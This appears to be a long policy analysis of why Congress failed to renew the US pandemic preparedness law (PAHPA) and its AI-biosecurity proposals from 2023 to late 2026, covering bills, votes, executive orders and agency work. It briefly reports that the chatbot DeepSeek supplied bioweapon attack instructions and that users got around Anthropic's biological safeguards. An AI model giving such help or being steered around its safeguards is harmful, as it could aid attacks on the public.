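In return for the short term, most of the main programmes got larger authorizations.

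| Programme | Last authorized yearly amount | December 2024 package |
|---|---|---|
| CDC grants to health departments | $685 million | $735 million |
| BARDA | $611.7 million | $950 million |
| Strategic National Stockpile | $750 million | $1.1 billion in 2025, $1.21 billion in 2026 |
| Work on pandemic influenza and other serious threats | $250 million | $335 million |
| National Disaster Medical System | $57.4 million | $65.9 million |
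| Pilot programme for state stockpiles | $3.5 billion | $3.365 billion in 2025, $3.265 billion in 2026 |

The increase for health departments went against House Republicans' July 2023 vote to hold CDC programmes at existing levels. House Republicans gave ground elsewhere too. The December text omits the rule requiring BARDA to sign contracts of at least five years and the industry advisory panel that Democrats had opposed. Instead of the panel, PHEMCE, the committee that ranks threats, would have had to consider input from industry and other stakeholders. The health package also omits the three House bills on the CDC and emergency powers.

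Democrats lost the measures on drug shortages. S. 2333 had a full title on them, but none of the package's ten titles had a section on shortages, and manufacturers would not have had to warn the FDA about surges in demand. The package kept only a planning duty, which would have extended the Assistant Secretary's existing planning for emergency medical supply needs to drug ingredients, device components and testing supplies. The Assistant Secretary's regular updates to White House officials would also have covered weaknesses in supply chains.

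Some of the Senate's other additions survived. HHS would have provided up to $20 million a year for wastewater testing for disease and up to $52 million for at least 12 regional biocontainment laboratories. The national board on public health data and the voluntary system for reporting laboratory accidents were dropped. A new section would have given people more time to seek compensation for injuries from COVID-19 vaccines and other countermeasures used in the pandemic, and let some claimants move from one federal compensation programme to another.

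The text shows that by December 2024 the two parties had found a version of PAHPA that both could accept, mostly by leaving out what had divided them. The dispute that held up the renewal in 2023 therefore cannot explain why it failed a second time. The text does not show which concessions the parties traded.

### What happened to the AI study

Title VI does not mention artificial intelligence, and none of the other nine health titles has a section on it. Section 407 of S. 2333, which would have commissioned the National Academies study, was dropped, and none of the duties in the two AI bills replaced it.

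The negotiators did amend the parts of the law where those duties would have fitted:

- The threat assessment duty in section 2811 gained only the director of the White House pandemic office as another official to work with, as in the Senate committee's draft.
- The Assistant Secretary's duty to coordinate emergency responses, which the strategy bill would have extended to AI, stayed as it was.
- The National Health Security Strategy would have had 13 goals instead of ten. One of the new goals concerned cyberattacks on health systems. Another had the heading "Other hazards" but covered only natural disasters.

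A few provisions might have helped against an AI-designed pathogen, though none mentioned AI. BARDA would have supported countermeasures for families of viruses, including products that work without identifying the exact pathogen. HHS would have had to tell Congress, when justifying the purchase of a countermeasure against a biological agent, whether that agent was especially likely to become resistant, a danger similar to one the strategy bill had named. But HHS could have done all of this without asking whether AI made such an agent easier to create.

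It is not clear why the negotiators dropped section 407. They kept the other National Academies study in S. 2333, on whether prizes could replace drug patents, though they removed the $3 million that the Senate committee's draft had authorized for it. Sanders, who chaired the committee, had championed prizes for years, and the AI study may have lacked a supporter with as much influence over the final text. Timing does not seem to explain the difference. If the package had been signed on 21 December 2024, the Academies' findings under section 407 might not have arrived until February 2027, after most of the renewal had expired. But the prize study had the same two-year deadline and a later start, since HHS had 90 days to seek that contract.

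Two other explanations are possible. House Republicans, who had wanted few additions to the renewal, may have resisted the study. Negotiators may also have thought the study unnecessary because the White House had ordered a similar one through the Department of Defense in October 2023. No public statement by the people who wrote the text supports either explanation.

The negotiators probably did not single out AI. Two related sections of S. 2333 were also dropped, one on voluntary screening guidance for synthetic DNA and one that would have extended controls on dangerous pathogens to synthetic versions. The negotiators seem to have cut back the Senate's biosecurity proposals more generally, including the AI study.

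### From the release of the text to the final vote

House and Senate leaders had hoped to publish the bill over the weekend of 14 December, but negotiations ran long. On Tuesday 17 December, members of both parties met to discuss the bill before they had seen it. Leaders released it a little after 6:30 that evening, The Dispatch (2024) reported, about three days before a government shutdown would begin. Elkind (2024), in *Congress unveils bill to avert Friday government shutdown*, described the bill as the second stopgap since the fiscal year ended in September.

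The bill needed Democratic support because Republicans had only a narrow majority in the House, Democrats still controlled the Senate, and Biden would have to sign it, so it contained much that Democrats wanted. Republicans also had a reason to hold out for a smaller bill, because they would control both chambers and the White House within five weeks.

Musk, whom Trump had chosen to help lead an effort to cut federal spending, began attacking the bill on X early on Wednesday 18 December. He wrote that it should not pass and that members who voted for it deserved to lose their seats. That afternoon Trump and JD Vance, the vice president-elect, issued a joint statement calling for a spending bill without what they described as Democratic giveaways. They also wanted Congress to raise the debt limit, the legal cap on federal borrowing, before Trump took office. By the evening the Speaker, Mike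 Johnson, had abandoned the agreement. H.R. 10445 never reached a vote. LegiScan's *US HB10445* (2024) shows no action after the House referred it to three committees on the day it was introduced.

On the morning of 19 December, a House member blamed the collapse on "agents of chaos", including Musk, according to the Congressional Record (2024). The House then recessed from 9:15 a.m. until 5:25 p.m. while Republican leaders prepared a replacement. When members returned, Tom Cole, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the Appropriations Committee, moved to pass H.R. 10515. This version kept the disaster aid but cut the health division from ten titles to four. It replaced the PAHPA title with a single section headed "National health security extensions". The bill also suspended the debt limit for two years, as Trump had asked.

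The House rejected the bill by 235 votes to 174. Cole had used a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, but the bill did not get even a simple majority. Nearly all Democrats and 38 Republicans voted against it.

The next day Cole brought up a third version, H.R. 10545, under the same procedure. It was similar to the second version but left out the debt limit. The House passed it by 366 votes to 34, with only Republicans opposed, and the Senate passed it that night by 85 to 11. Biden signed it on 21 December as Public Law 118-158.

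| | H.R. 10445 | H.R. 10515 | H.R. 10545 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Released 17 December | House vote 19 December | House vote 20 December |
| PAHPA | Revised and renewed to the end of 2026 | Short extension of some provisions | Short extension of some provisions |
| AI and biological weapons | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Debt limit | No change | Suspended for two years | No change |
| House vote | None | 174–235 | 366–34 |
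| Senate vote | None | None | 85–11 |

### Did anyone object to PAHPA or to AI?

The votes are the best evidence that PAHPA did not cause the collapse. H.R. 10515 failed badly even though it had no PAHPA renewal. H.R. 10545, which treated PAHPA in much the same way, passed easily after the debt limit provision was removed. Chip Roy, the Texas Republican who had earlier threatened to oppose a PAHPA renewal, spoke against H.R. 10515 because it allowed more borrowing without spending cuts. Democrats objected that Republicans had broken a finalized agreement.

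Members never voted on H.R. 10445, so these votes cannot show how they would have treated it. But Trump and Musk publicly objected to the bill as a whole, and removing the PAHPA title would have made little difference to its length or cost. Republican leaders dropped nearly everything that was not urgent, whether or not anyone disliked it, including the SUPPORT Act renewal, which the House committee had approved unanimously in 2023.

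One claim Musk spread, that the bill funded "bioweapon labs", did touch on the PAHPA title. It apparently referred to the section on regional biocontainment laboratories, under which HHS would have supported facilities at American institutions that study dangerous pathogens to prepare for outbreaks. The laboratories would have had to accept federal inspections, and nothing in the section provided for weapons work. The claim may have hardened some opposition to the package, but it was one of many that circulated that day, alongside exaggerated figures for a congressional pay rise. It is better evidence that long bills give opponents more to attack than that anyone was campaigning against PAHPA.

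Conservatives who wanted to cut preparedness funding may also have welcomed the loss of the title. Their earlier threats make that plausible, but they did not need to act on them in December because the package failed for other reasons.

As for AI, there was nothing in the PAHPA title for anyone to oppose.

### What the enacted law kept

The *American Relief Act, 2025* (H.R. 10545) funded the government through 14 March 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section-by-Section Summary of the Full-Year Continuing Appropriations Act, 2025*. Preparedness programmes therefore kept operating on temporary funding. The act put its public health extensions in a separate title, which also included money for community health centers and diabetes programmes.

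The law extended only some of PAHPA's authorities, and only through 31 March 2025, three months beyond their previous end date. ASTHO, the association of state health officials, regretted in its update *December* (2024) that Congress had again failed to reauthorize the Hospital Preparedness Program and the CDC's grants to health departments. Both could still receive money, as they had since September 2023, but the larger authorizations in the December package were lost. The package's policy changes were also lost, including BARDA's work on virus families and the new goals for the National Health Security Strategy.

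Like the four extensions before it, this one did nothing for the AI proposals.

### The end of the 118th Congress

Small bills could still become law in the last days of the 118th Congress, which ended at noon on 3 January 2025, but none of the PAHPA or AI bills did. LegiScan lists one measure related to the December package, H.R. 4136, that became law on 2 January.

Every pending bill died when the 118th Congress ended, including both versions of the risk assessment bill, the strategy bill, the gene synthesis bills of July 2023 and the rival House renewals, H.R. 4421 and H.R. 4697. S. 2333, the only one of these bills with an AI study, had been on the Senate calendar for almost 16 months, and H.R. 10445 had been introduced 17 days earlier.

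Many of the proposals' sponsors left Congress at the same time. Dan Crenshaw was the only one of the risk assessment bill's five House sponsors to return. Anna Eshoo retired, Dean Phillips did not seek re-election, David Trone had given up his seat to run for the Senate, and Marcus Molinaro had lost his in November. Two of the four lead sponsors of S. 2333, Bob Casey and Mitt Romney, also left. Edward Markey and Ted Budd kept their seats.

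## What has Congress done with these proposals since January 2025?

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the AI proposals and had not renewed PAHPA. Senators Ted Budd and Edward Markey reintroduced the strategy bill in February 2025 as S. 501, but the risk assessment bill appears to have no successor. Members tried twice more to renew PAHPA, with S. 891 in March 2025 and with a House bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Neal Dunn introduced in November 2026. Newer bills on AI and biology would give the work to the Department of Commerce or to several agencies jointly, rather than to HHS. Any of these bills not enacted by 3 January 2027 will expire when the 119th Congress ends.

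### The strategy bill returns as S. 501

Budd introduced S. 501 on 10 February 2025 with Markey as cosponsor, and the Senate referred it to its health committee. The bill keeps all the main elements of the 2023 version, including the 180-day deadline for the HHS strategy. AI companies had released far more capable models since 2023, but the bill's minimum list of dangers is still limited to biological ones, although Budd's announcement also mentions chemical weapons.

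Budd's office cited the same two studies as in 2023, again with the wrong date for the toxic-molecule experiment, and added a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese AI app DeepSeek had provided instructions for a bioweapon attack. Such a report can show that a chatbot fails to refuse a dangerous request, but not whether the instructions would work or whether the user could have found them with a search engine, so the sponsors still had no measurement of uplift. The example does strengthen their case for a plan to respond to misuse, because Congress has little power over a developer in China.

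Markey said the bill should be "paired with robust federal investment in research". S. 501 provides none, so Congress would have to fund that research through another law.

S. 501 appears not to have moved past committee. The Congressional Research Service's November 2026 overview of AI and biosecurity lists three bills from the 119th Congress but does not include S. 501.

### No sign of the risk assessment bill

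Budd and Markey announced two AI bills in July 2023 but only one in February 2025. Anna Eshoo, who led the House version of the risk assessment bill, had retired. The research service's overview does not mention a new version of that bill, but this is weak evidence that none exists because the overview also leaves out S. 501.

Eshoo's retirement could explain why no one reintroduced the House bill, but both Senate sponsors kept their seats. They may have preferred S. 501, which has a deadline, or decided that HHS was no longer the right place to assess AI models. Their announcement of S. 501 does not mention the other bill.

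S. 501 would require HHS to plan for AI misuse, but without the risk assessment bill, HHS would have no specific duty to find out what AI models can do. HHS would be much less accountable for the quality of the evidence behind its plan than for writing one.

### S. 891 and the revived health package

In March 2025 senators revived the health package that had collapsed the previous December. S. 891, the Bipartisan Health Care Act, again had ten titles, with PAHPA as Title VI. The sponsors seem to have made few changes. The Senate Finance Committee's section-by-section summary, *The Bipartisan Health Care Act*, still lists the title on opioid addiction with 2024 in its name.

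S. 891 would have renewed most PAHPA programmes through the end of 2026. The authorizations for BARDA and the Strategic National Stockpile would have ended three months earlier, at the end of fiscal year 2026, while Project BioShield would have continued through 2034. The bill also kept the December package's provisions on wastewater testing, regional biocontainment laboratories and countermeasures for families of viruses.

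Like the December package, the summary lists no AI study, assessment or strategy.

The summary has a heading in the middle of Title VI that reads "Title IV—Strengthening Biosecurity", with no biosecurity sections beneath it. The biosecurity title of S. 2333, the 2023 Senate bill, was also Title IV, and it contained the AI study. The heading is probably left over from an earlier document.

Congress did not pass S. 891. If it had passed that March, the renewal would have lasted less than two years, and members would have been negotiating another by late 2026. Supporters of an AI provision would have had to wait for that next bill.

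### What the funding laws of 2025 and 2026 did

After the December 2024 collapse, Congress passed the American Relief Act, which extended some of PAHPA's temporary powers only to 31 March 2025. Congress continued to rely on stopgaps after that. *Legislative Update MY26* (2026), from NEMA, the association of state emergency management directors, describes a series of continuing resolutions interrupted by a record 43-day government shutdown. In February 2026, Murphy, writing for the association of state health officials, described the authorization for many PAHPA programmes as "cobbled together" through such laws.

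That month Congress finished a larger package that funded HHS for fiscal year 2026. The package also extended for one to five years various health programmes that had expired on 30 January, according to the National Law Review's *Key Takeaways- Health-Related Provisions In the FY 2026 Minibus* (2026).

The package included much of S. 891. The National Law Review lists six public health initiatives that Congress authorized, each of which had a section in S. 891: maternal deaths, organ transplants, sickle cell disease, respite care, preterm births and the mental health of health workers. S. 891 also had counterparts to the new rules for pharmacy benefit managers and the Food and Drug Administration's added powers over children's cancer research. PAHPA is not on the list, and Murphy still described its renewal as overdue two weeks later.

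The lack of a legislative vehicle cannot fully explain why PAHPA was not renewed, because one was available in February 2026 and included several of the measures that had been bundled with PAHPA in the failed packages. Murphy blames the size of the PAHPA bill and competition from other priorities, mainly government funding. Timing may also have mattered, because by February 2026 the text of S. 891 would have renewed most programmes for less than 11 months, and Dunn and Trahan were already preparing a new bill.

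It is less clear whether the powers with true end dates, such as the authority to reassign state health staff in an emergency, were still in force in 2026. Murphy does not list the powers that each stopgap extended, and the National Law Review's short summary could have left out a minor extension.

### The Trahan and Dunn bill

Dunn, a Florida Republican and physician, took over the House renewal with Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as co-leader. Richard Hudson's 2023 bills had divided the Energy and Commerce Committee along party lines, so starting with a sponsor from each party removed one obstacle. The two asked interested groups for advice before writing the bill. GHTC (2026), a coalition that promotes global health technologies, replied on 18 February. It welcomed the bipartisan effort and argued that a renewal would also need the House and Senate to cooperate.

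Murphy's account of a panel at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gives some idea of what preparedness specialists wanted from the new bill. Speakers asked for steadier funding and a better balance between stockpiles and domestic manufacturing. A Pennsylvania health official wanted states to have a voice in PHEMCE, the committee that ranks threats. Tom Inglesby, the center's director, talked about the uncertainty that the lapse had caused and about supplies of protective equipment. His center had endorsed both AI bills in 2023, but Murphy does not mention AI, though the speakers may have raised it.

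Trahan and Dunn introduced the Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act on 24 November 2026, 40 days before the end of the 119th Congress. Trahan's office says it would renew the main existing programmes: support for hospitals and health departments, medical countermeasures, the stockpile, coordination between agencies and congressional oversight. Trahan pointed to measles and flu, while Dunn cited new strains of Ebola, a suspected plague-related incident in Russia and Iran's nuclear ambitions.

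The bill's text does not appear to have been public by early December 2026, so it is not known whether it mentions AI. Neither sponsor mentioned AI in their statement, but they could easily have left a short provision like the 2023 study out of a press release. The bill also aims to prepare for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and HHS could treat AI as part of that work without new wording.

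Trahan knew the subject, having released a long draft bill on AI with Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, less than six months earlier. She may have chosen to deal with AI in that bill and keep it out of the health renewal, but she has not publicly explained how the two bills relate.

### Newer bills that give the work to other agencies

Budd joined Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, on a bill about engineering biology, the use of design tools to reprogram living cells. The U.S. Senate's *Engineering Biology Readiness Act* (2026), S. 4363, dates from 21 April 2026. It would add a new subject to the biodefense threat assessment, which several departments and agencies already update every two years. The next update after enactment would have to cover:

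- the current and expected threat from engineering biology
- the government's research on defences against it
- existing laws and programmes, with their gaps and overlaps
- recommendations, including proposed legislation and an estimate of the funding needed.

Congress would receive the findings in unclassified form, with a classified annex if necessary. This would make them easier to share than the strategy in S. 501, which HHS could give to congressional committees alone. The agencies would also have to consult industry, academics and civil society, including life scientists who had received no federal grant or contract in the previous five years and so would not depend on the agencies for money.

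S. 4363 doesn't mention AI, but its definition of risk includes the misuse of "methods, tools, or information" related to engineering biology, which is broad enough to cover AI software that designs proteins or DNA. A general chatbot that explains laboratory methods would probably count too, if someone misused it for engineering biology. But the agencies could complete the analysis with little attention to AI, which is the problem the 2023 bills were meant to solve. They would also have to do the analysis for only one update.

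The bill would also renew yearly briefings to Congress on the National Biodefense Strategy, a requirement that ended on 1 March 2025. *Kaine and Budd Introduce Bill to Boost Safety and Security*, from Sen. Tim Kaine's office, cites new biotechnologies and the reorganization of biosecurity agencies as reasons. The briefings would continue until five years after Congress enacts the defence policy law for fiscal year 2027. This wording suggests that the sponsors saw that law as a possible way to pass their bill, since Congress passes a defence policy law every year.

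On 26 February 2026, Senators Todd Young, Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952), which starts from AI rather than biology. Hickenlooper had worked with Budd on the voluntary gene synthesis bill in 2023. The new bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, 90 days to establish a Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation. NIST already has an office with almost the same name, but Congress has never put it into law.

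The center would have 17 functions, including examining safeguards against the "unintended use" of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and energy-security threats. The drafters probably meant uses that the developer did not intend, since a person who uses a chatbot to make a weapon does so on purpose. The risk assessment bill avoided this ambiguity by covering both intentional and unintentional use.

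This function has no deadline or separate report, so the center could give it much or little attention. The center would assess AI systems using public information or information that companies chose to provide. Companies could refuse to cooperate, as under the 2023 bills. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the Senate Commerce Committee approved an earlier version of S. 3952 by voice vote in 2024, which gives the bill a better record in committee than either of the 2023 AI bills.

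Trahan and Obernolte's draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also put the center into law. The sponsors released it for comment in June and did not commit to a date for introducing it. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, it would authorize $100 million a year for the center in fiscal years 2027 to 2029. In 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative had requested at least $8 million a year for the center.

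The center would write voluntary standards, evaluate AI systems and monitor progress in AI. Unlike the 2023 AI bills, the draft would also require large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the government. FedScoop does not mention biological weapons in its account, so it is unclear how much of the center's work would concern them.

The draft's length and scope could slow it down. It is nearly 270 pages long and would stop states from regulating the development of the most advanced AI models, though states could still regulate models after deployment. Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored the draft, argued that differing state laws would put American companies at a disadvantage to China. A member who supports the center might still vote against the bill because it limits state regulation.

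Other proposals overlap with these. Representative Ted Lieu's House bill, the American Leadership in AI Act, would also direct NIST to establish a center for AI standards, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. The House sent it to seven committees. Another Senate bill, S. 4069, would have NIST set standards for preparing biological data for use in AI models, mainly to make the data more useful rather than to assess weapons risks.

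| | Who would do the work | What they would produce | Mentions AI | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 501 | The HHS Secretary | A strategy within 180 days | Yes | Referred to the Senate health committee |
| S. 4363 | Several agencies, through the biodefense threat assessment | One analysis with recommendations, unclassified | No | Referred to the Senate homeland security committee |
| S. 3952 | A center at NIST | Voluntary best practices, with work on weapons safeguards | Yes | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee |
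| June 2026 House draft | The same center, in Commerce | Voluntary standards and evaluations of AI systems | Yes | Discussion draft |

NIST is better suited than ASPR to testing AI models, and a permanent center could repeat its tests as the models change. But neither Commerce proposal replaces the strategy bill, because a center for AI standards would not normally decide how many hospital beds a region needs or which countermeasures to buy. Of the four proposals in the table, only S. 501 would have HHS plan for what happens if prevention fails.

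### The last weeks of the 119th Congress

Government funding was due to run out on 11 December 2026. In mid-November, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) expected another short stopgap funding bill to last into early 2027. The firm also expected the Senate to release the bill that funds HHS last or close to last, if at all.

A health package was still possible. On the day Trahan and Dunn introduced their bill, National Journal's *Committee leaders seek new pay-fors for potential health care package* (2026) reported that committee leaders were looking for ways to pay for one. Finding the money was harder because the administration had drained the Medicare Improvement Fund. A PAHPA renewal might need less of it than changes to Medicare, because the renewal would mostly authorize spending that Congress would vote on later. Legal 500's *5 Things To Know About Healthcare Policy After The Midterms*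 (2026) also said that cheap or bipartisan proposals could join the year-end negotiations, but described the window for broader health legislation as narrow.

With so little time left, congressional leaders would probably have to add the Trahan and Dunn text directly to a larger bill, as they did with PAHPA in December 2024. The Congressional Research Service had already written in November that the 120th Congress, which starts after the deadline, might consider legislation on AI and biology.

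Sponsors who reintroduce their bills in January will face different committee leaders, because Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. In *Health Care Policy In A Divided Government* (2026), Mintz expects Frank Pallone to chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee and Bernie Sanders to chair the Senate health committee. Sanders co-sponsored the 2023 renewal that contained the AI study, but he chaired the committee when negotiators dropped the study in December 2024.

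## Has the federal government done this work without the bills?

The federal government has done only part of this work. Federal agencies have studied whether people could use AI to make biological weapons, and the Department of Commerce tests some AI models with the companies that build them. But no agency appears to publish a regular assessment of the risk, and there is no sign that HHS has written the response strategy that the strategy bill called for. Most of the work has been done under executive orders and voluntary agreements, which a president or a company can end at any time.

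| Duty in the 2023 bills | Has an agency done it? | Under what authority? | Is the result public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess whether AI could help people make biological weapons | Yes, at least once. The Department of Homeland Security reported in 2024 and the National Academies in 2025 | An October 2023 executive order, since revoked | Yes |
| Monitor the risk regularly (optional in the bill) | Partly. The Department of Commerce tests some models | Voluntary agreements with AI companies | A few results |
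| Summarize the assessment in the National Health Security Strategy (optional in the bill) | No sign of it | Section 2802, which does not mention AI | The 2023–2026 strategy is public, but no 2026 edition appears to be |
| Write an HHS strategy for responding to AI misuse | No sign of it | HHS could use its existing powers | Nothing found |
| Name gaps in public health capabilities | For medical countermeasures in general, but not for AI | Section 2811 | Yes, in a July 2026 budget plan |
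| Set measures of success | For medical countermeasures in general, but not for AI | Section 2811 | Yes, in the same plan |

Agencies may also have done classified work that would not appear in this table.

### The 2023 executive order and its two studies

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, about three months after members introduced the bills. It gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The risk assessment bill called for a similar assessment, but it set no deadline and assigned the work to a different department. Homeland Security finished its report in April 2024 and later published it. The department warned that AI could lower the barriers for people planning such attacks.

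The order also had the Department of Defense commission a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity, much as section 407 of the Senate reauthorization bill would have had HHS do. The Academies published the study in March 2025. They found that existing AI tools could design simpler things, such as toxins, but not an entirely new virus.

Within months, researchers had made working bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, from complete AI-generated genomes. Pannu (2025), in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, told a House subcommittee that this was an important proof of concept for using AI to design pathogens. Bacteriophages do not infect people, and the researchers were specialists, but the experiment shows how quickly a single study of AI can need updating.

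President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Both studies are still useful, but no department now has a duty under the order to update them or act on their advice. The revocation also ended a requirement for developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government.

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Its biosecurity section recommended that federally funded institutions buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and that suppliers share information about suspicious customers. It also recommended that Commerce, national security agencies and research institutions build and update tests of AI models. None of these recommendations assigned HHS to plan a medical response.

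### Testing by the Department of Commerce

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department office that tests AI models for national security risks. In late 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart published test results for one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. The tests, which included biological tasks, came closer to measuring uplift than anything HHS is known to have done, but testing what a model can do does not show how much it helps a person in a laboratory.

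Companies can report their own safety results to CAISI, but Pannu noted that no federal law requires them to. She welcomed the center's work with AI companies on large language models but said that automated laboratories that AI helps run and biological AI models had not received the same treatment. Developers train biological AI models on data such as DNA and protein sequences instead of ordinary text.

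Developers and outside researchers have claimed that biological AI models can design new outer shells for viruses, predict how pathogens will evolve and write DNA sequences that evade screening software. Many of these models have legitimate uses, but a model that designs a harmless virus to carry gene therapy could also help someone design a more dangerous one. Pannu said developers often release new models without basic safety assessments, and that experts do not yet agree on which capabilities matter most or how to test for them.

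She wanted CAISI to keep a list of dangerous capabilities, review it at least every six months and develop tests to use before a model is released.

Much of the public evidence on recent models comes from their developers. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that people had used its models in ways that got around its biological safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service. The company described them as working scientists and did not claim that they intended harm. SecureBio, a nonprofit, reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and called its review the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS*. An outside review makes a company's claims easier to trust, but Anthropic could have refused to allow this one.

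OpenAI has also privately briefed the White House and about half a dozen agencies on biological risks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, citing the Washington Post. Such briefings may help officials plan, but they do not give Congress or hospitals a written assessment to use.

### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

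In May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research, which led to two new policies in 2026. The first, released in July, is the United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research. It replaced a 2024 policy on research that could produce dangerous pathogens.

HHS announced that the new policy focuses on the possible consequences of research instead of a limited list of pathogens. Researchers, their institutions and federal agencies must assess the risks before the government awards funding. This approach suits AI-designed agents better than a list, because a list would not include a new design.

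The policy applies when researchers plan to make or modify an agent that came from computer-based work and meets the policy's definition of dangerous gain of function. Gain of function means giving a pathogen new or stronger abilities. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if it produces software that can design new biological agents. The exception is work involving an "entity of concern", such as certain foreign countries.

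For example, the policy could cover a university team that planned to make a more transmissible influenza virus it had designed with AI, but generally would not cover a company that had released the design software. The policy does not require AI developers to test their models, report the results or restrict who can use them.

### The November 2026 policy on synthetic DNA

The White House released its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. It requires anyone who receives federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify that their customers and the sequences they order are legitimate. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, must write the standards and the procedures for testing suppliers and equipment.

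The policy places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers. An AI company that ordered DNA with federal life sciences funding would have to follow the rules as a customer, but it would not have to change its models.

There is a good case for concentrating on suppliers, because they can stop a dangerous order whether the customer used a chatbot, a specialised model or a textbook. But screening tools must recognise designs unlike any known pathogen, so NIST's new standards will matter more than the general requirement to screen.

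The larger gap is that the policy covers only buyers with federal life sciences funding. Executive Order 14292 also called for a legislative proposal to cover everyone else. In 2026 a group of scientists, biotechnology developers and AI companies asked Congress to make screening mandatory, as Edward Markey and Anna Eshoo had proposed in 2023.

The policy was also about 15 months late. The order gave officials 90 days, until August 2025, to revise the Biden administration's screening framework. Pannu warned in December 2025 that the delay had left the industry without clear rules.

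HHS had already done some of this work without an instruction from Congress. The *2023 Screening Framework Guidance* (HHS, 2023) updated the department's 2010 advice and extended it to customers and makers of benchtop synthesizers. This achieved one of the main aims of Ted Budd and John Hickenlooper's bill, introduced the same year, but the guidance remained voluntary.

### What HHS and ASPR have done

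ASPR's National Health Security Strategy for 2023–2026 sets three broad goals: stronger health systems, better protection against disease and other threats, and a reliable supply of countermeasures. One objective under these goals covers cybersecurity, but none mentions AI.

The strategy has an implementation plan, and ASPR published an evaluation of progress under the previous edition. HHS could therefore already use the plan to set measures for AI preparedness and a later evaluation to report on them. The next edition was due in 2026, but HHS does not appear to have published it by early December.

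ASPR's strategic plan treats AI only as a tool. Its *Goal 5* lists the limited use of AI among the problems holding back health security. One objective is to make life science research safer and more secure. This could cover AI-designed pathogens, but the objective does not mention them.

The most detailed recent document is ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), which covers fiscal years 2025 to 2029. It too discusses AI only as a tool, for example in digital diagnostics and in developing countermeasures faster.

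The plan does identify gaps that would matter after an AI-assisted attack. Drug developers have too few products that each work against many viruses or treat symptoms whatever the cause. The stockpile's funding has not kept up with the products it needs. ASPR estimates that HHS agencies need $66.9 billion for countermeasures over the five years, but funding held at the level proposed for 2026 would cover only about half of that.

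Some of the budget plan's performance measures could also serve as models for an AI strategy. ASPR counts 110 approvals, licences and clearances for BARDA-supported products, up from 86 in January 2024. HHS also aims to be able to produce and distribute a finished pandemic influenza vaccine within 12 weeks of a pandemic declaration. It could set a similar target for an unfamiliar virus designed with AI, but the plan does not include one.

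ASPR's approach suggests a reasonable argument against a separate AI strategy. Doctors must treat an infection whether it came from an animal, an ordinary laboratory or an AI design. ASPR groups natural and engineered drug resistance together because the countermeasures would be similar. About a third of the estimated need, $22.46 billion, is for products and technologies that could work against several threats or an unknown one.

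This argument is stronger for treatment than for planning. If AI made attacks more likely, or helped an attacker choose an agent that resisted stockpiled drugs, HHS might need to change what it bought and how much, and it cannot judge that without some assessment of AI. The estimates also describe what agencies think they need, so they don't show that the products will exist.

Prashant Yadav, a countermeasures specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the budget plan was not a cohesive plan of action, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. The law requires a budget from ASPR, so this was a lot to expect of one document. But his criticism helps explain why the budget plan cannot replace the strategy bill, which would have required a framework for preparing and responding.

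HHS may be taking a larger role in other work on AI and biological risks. According to The Jerusalem Post, Politico reported in August 2026 that the White House was starting an initiative on these risks with its cybersecurity office and a senior HHS official. The initiative has no known published strategy.

### Who should lead?

No single federal agency has ever had overall responsibility for biosecurity. The case for giving HHS that role is that it supports hospitals, buys countermeasures and coordinates the medical response after an attack, and that the Assistant Secretary already has a legal duty to track threats.

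The argument for Commerce and the security agencies focuses on an earlier stage, the AI models themselves. Commerce's CAISI has working relationships with AI companies, and intelligence agencies know more about who might want to carry out an attack.

Pannu proposed that CAISI define and test dangerous capabilities, that the National Institutes of Health update laboratory safety rules to cover AI-designed agents, and that the White House science office write rules for access to sensitive biological data. She wanted one agency to oversee gene synthesis and suggested either Commerce or HHS. Her five main recommendations did not include an HHS plan for responding to an AI-assisted attack.

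In *Deterrence by Resilience*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in August 2026, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues warn that abilities once limited to state weapons programmes are becoming available to new groups. They cover preventing attacks, including the risks of AI models and DNA order screening, as well as detection, tracing the attacker, medical response and recovery. A programme this broad would need both the departments that can test models and those that can care for patients.

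The government already divides countermeasure work in a similar way. Homeland Security identifies material threats and BARDA develops products against them, according to ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request Highlights*. BARDA can use Project BioShield money only for threats that Homeland Security has formally identified. If CAISI found that a model made a new kind of agent practical, its findings might have to pass through Homeland Security before HHS could use that money. A sensible division of work would need a reliable way to pass on such findings, and neither 2023 bill would have created one.

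Each possible leader has also lost capacity or faced proposed cuts:

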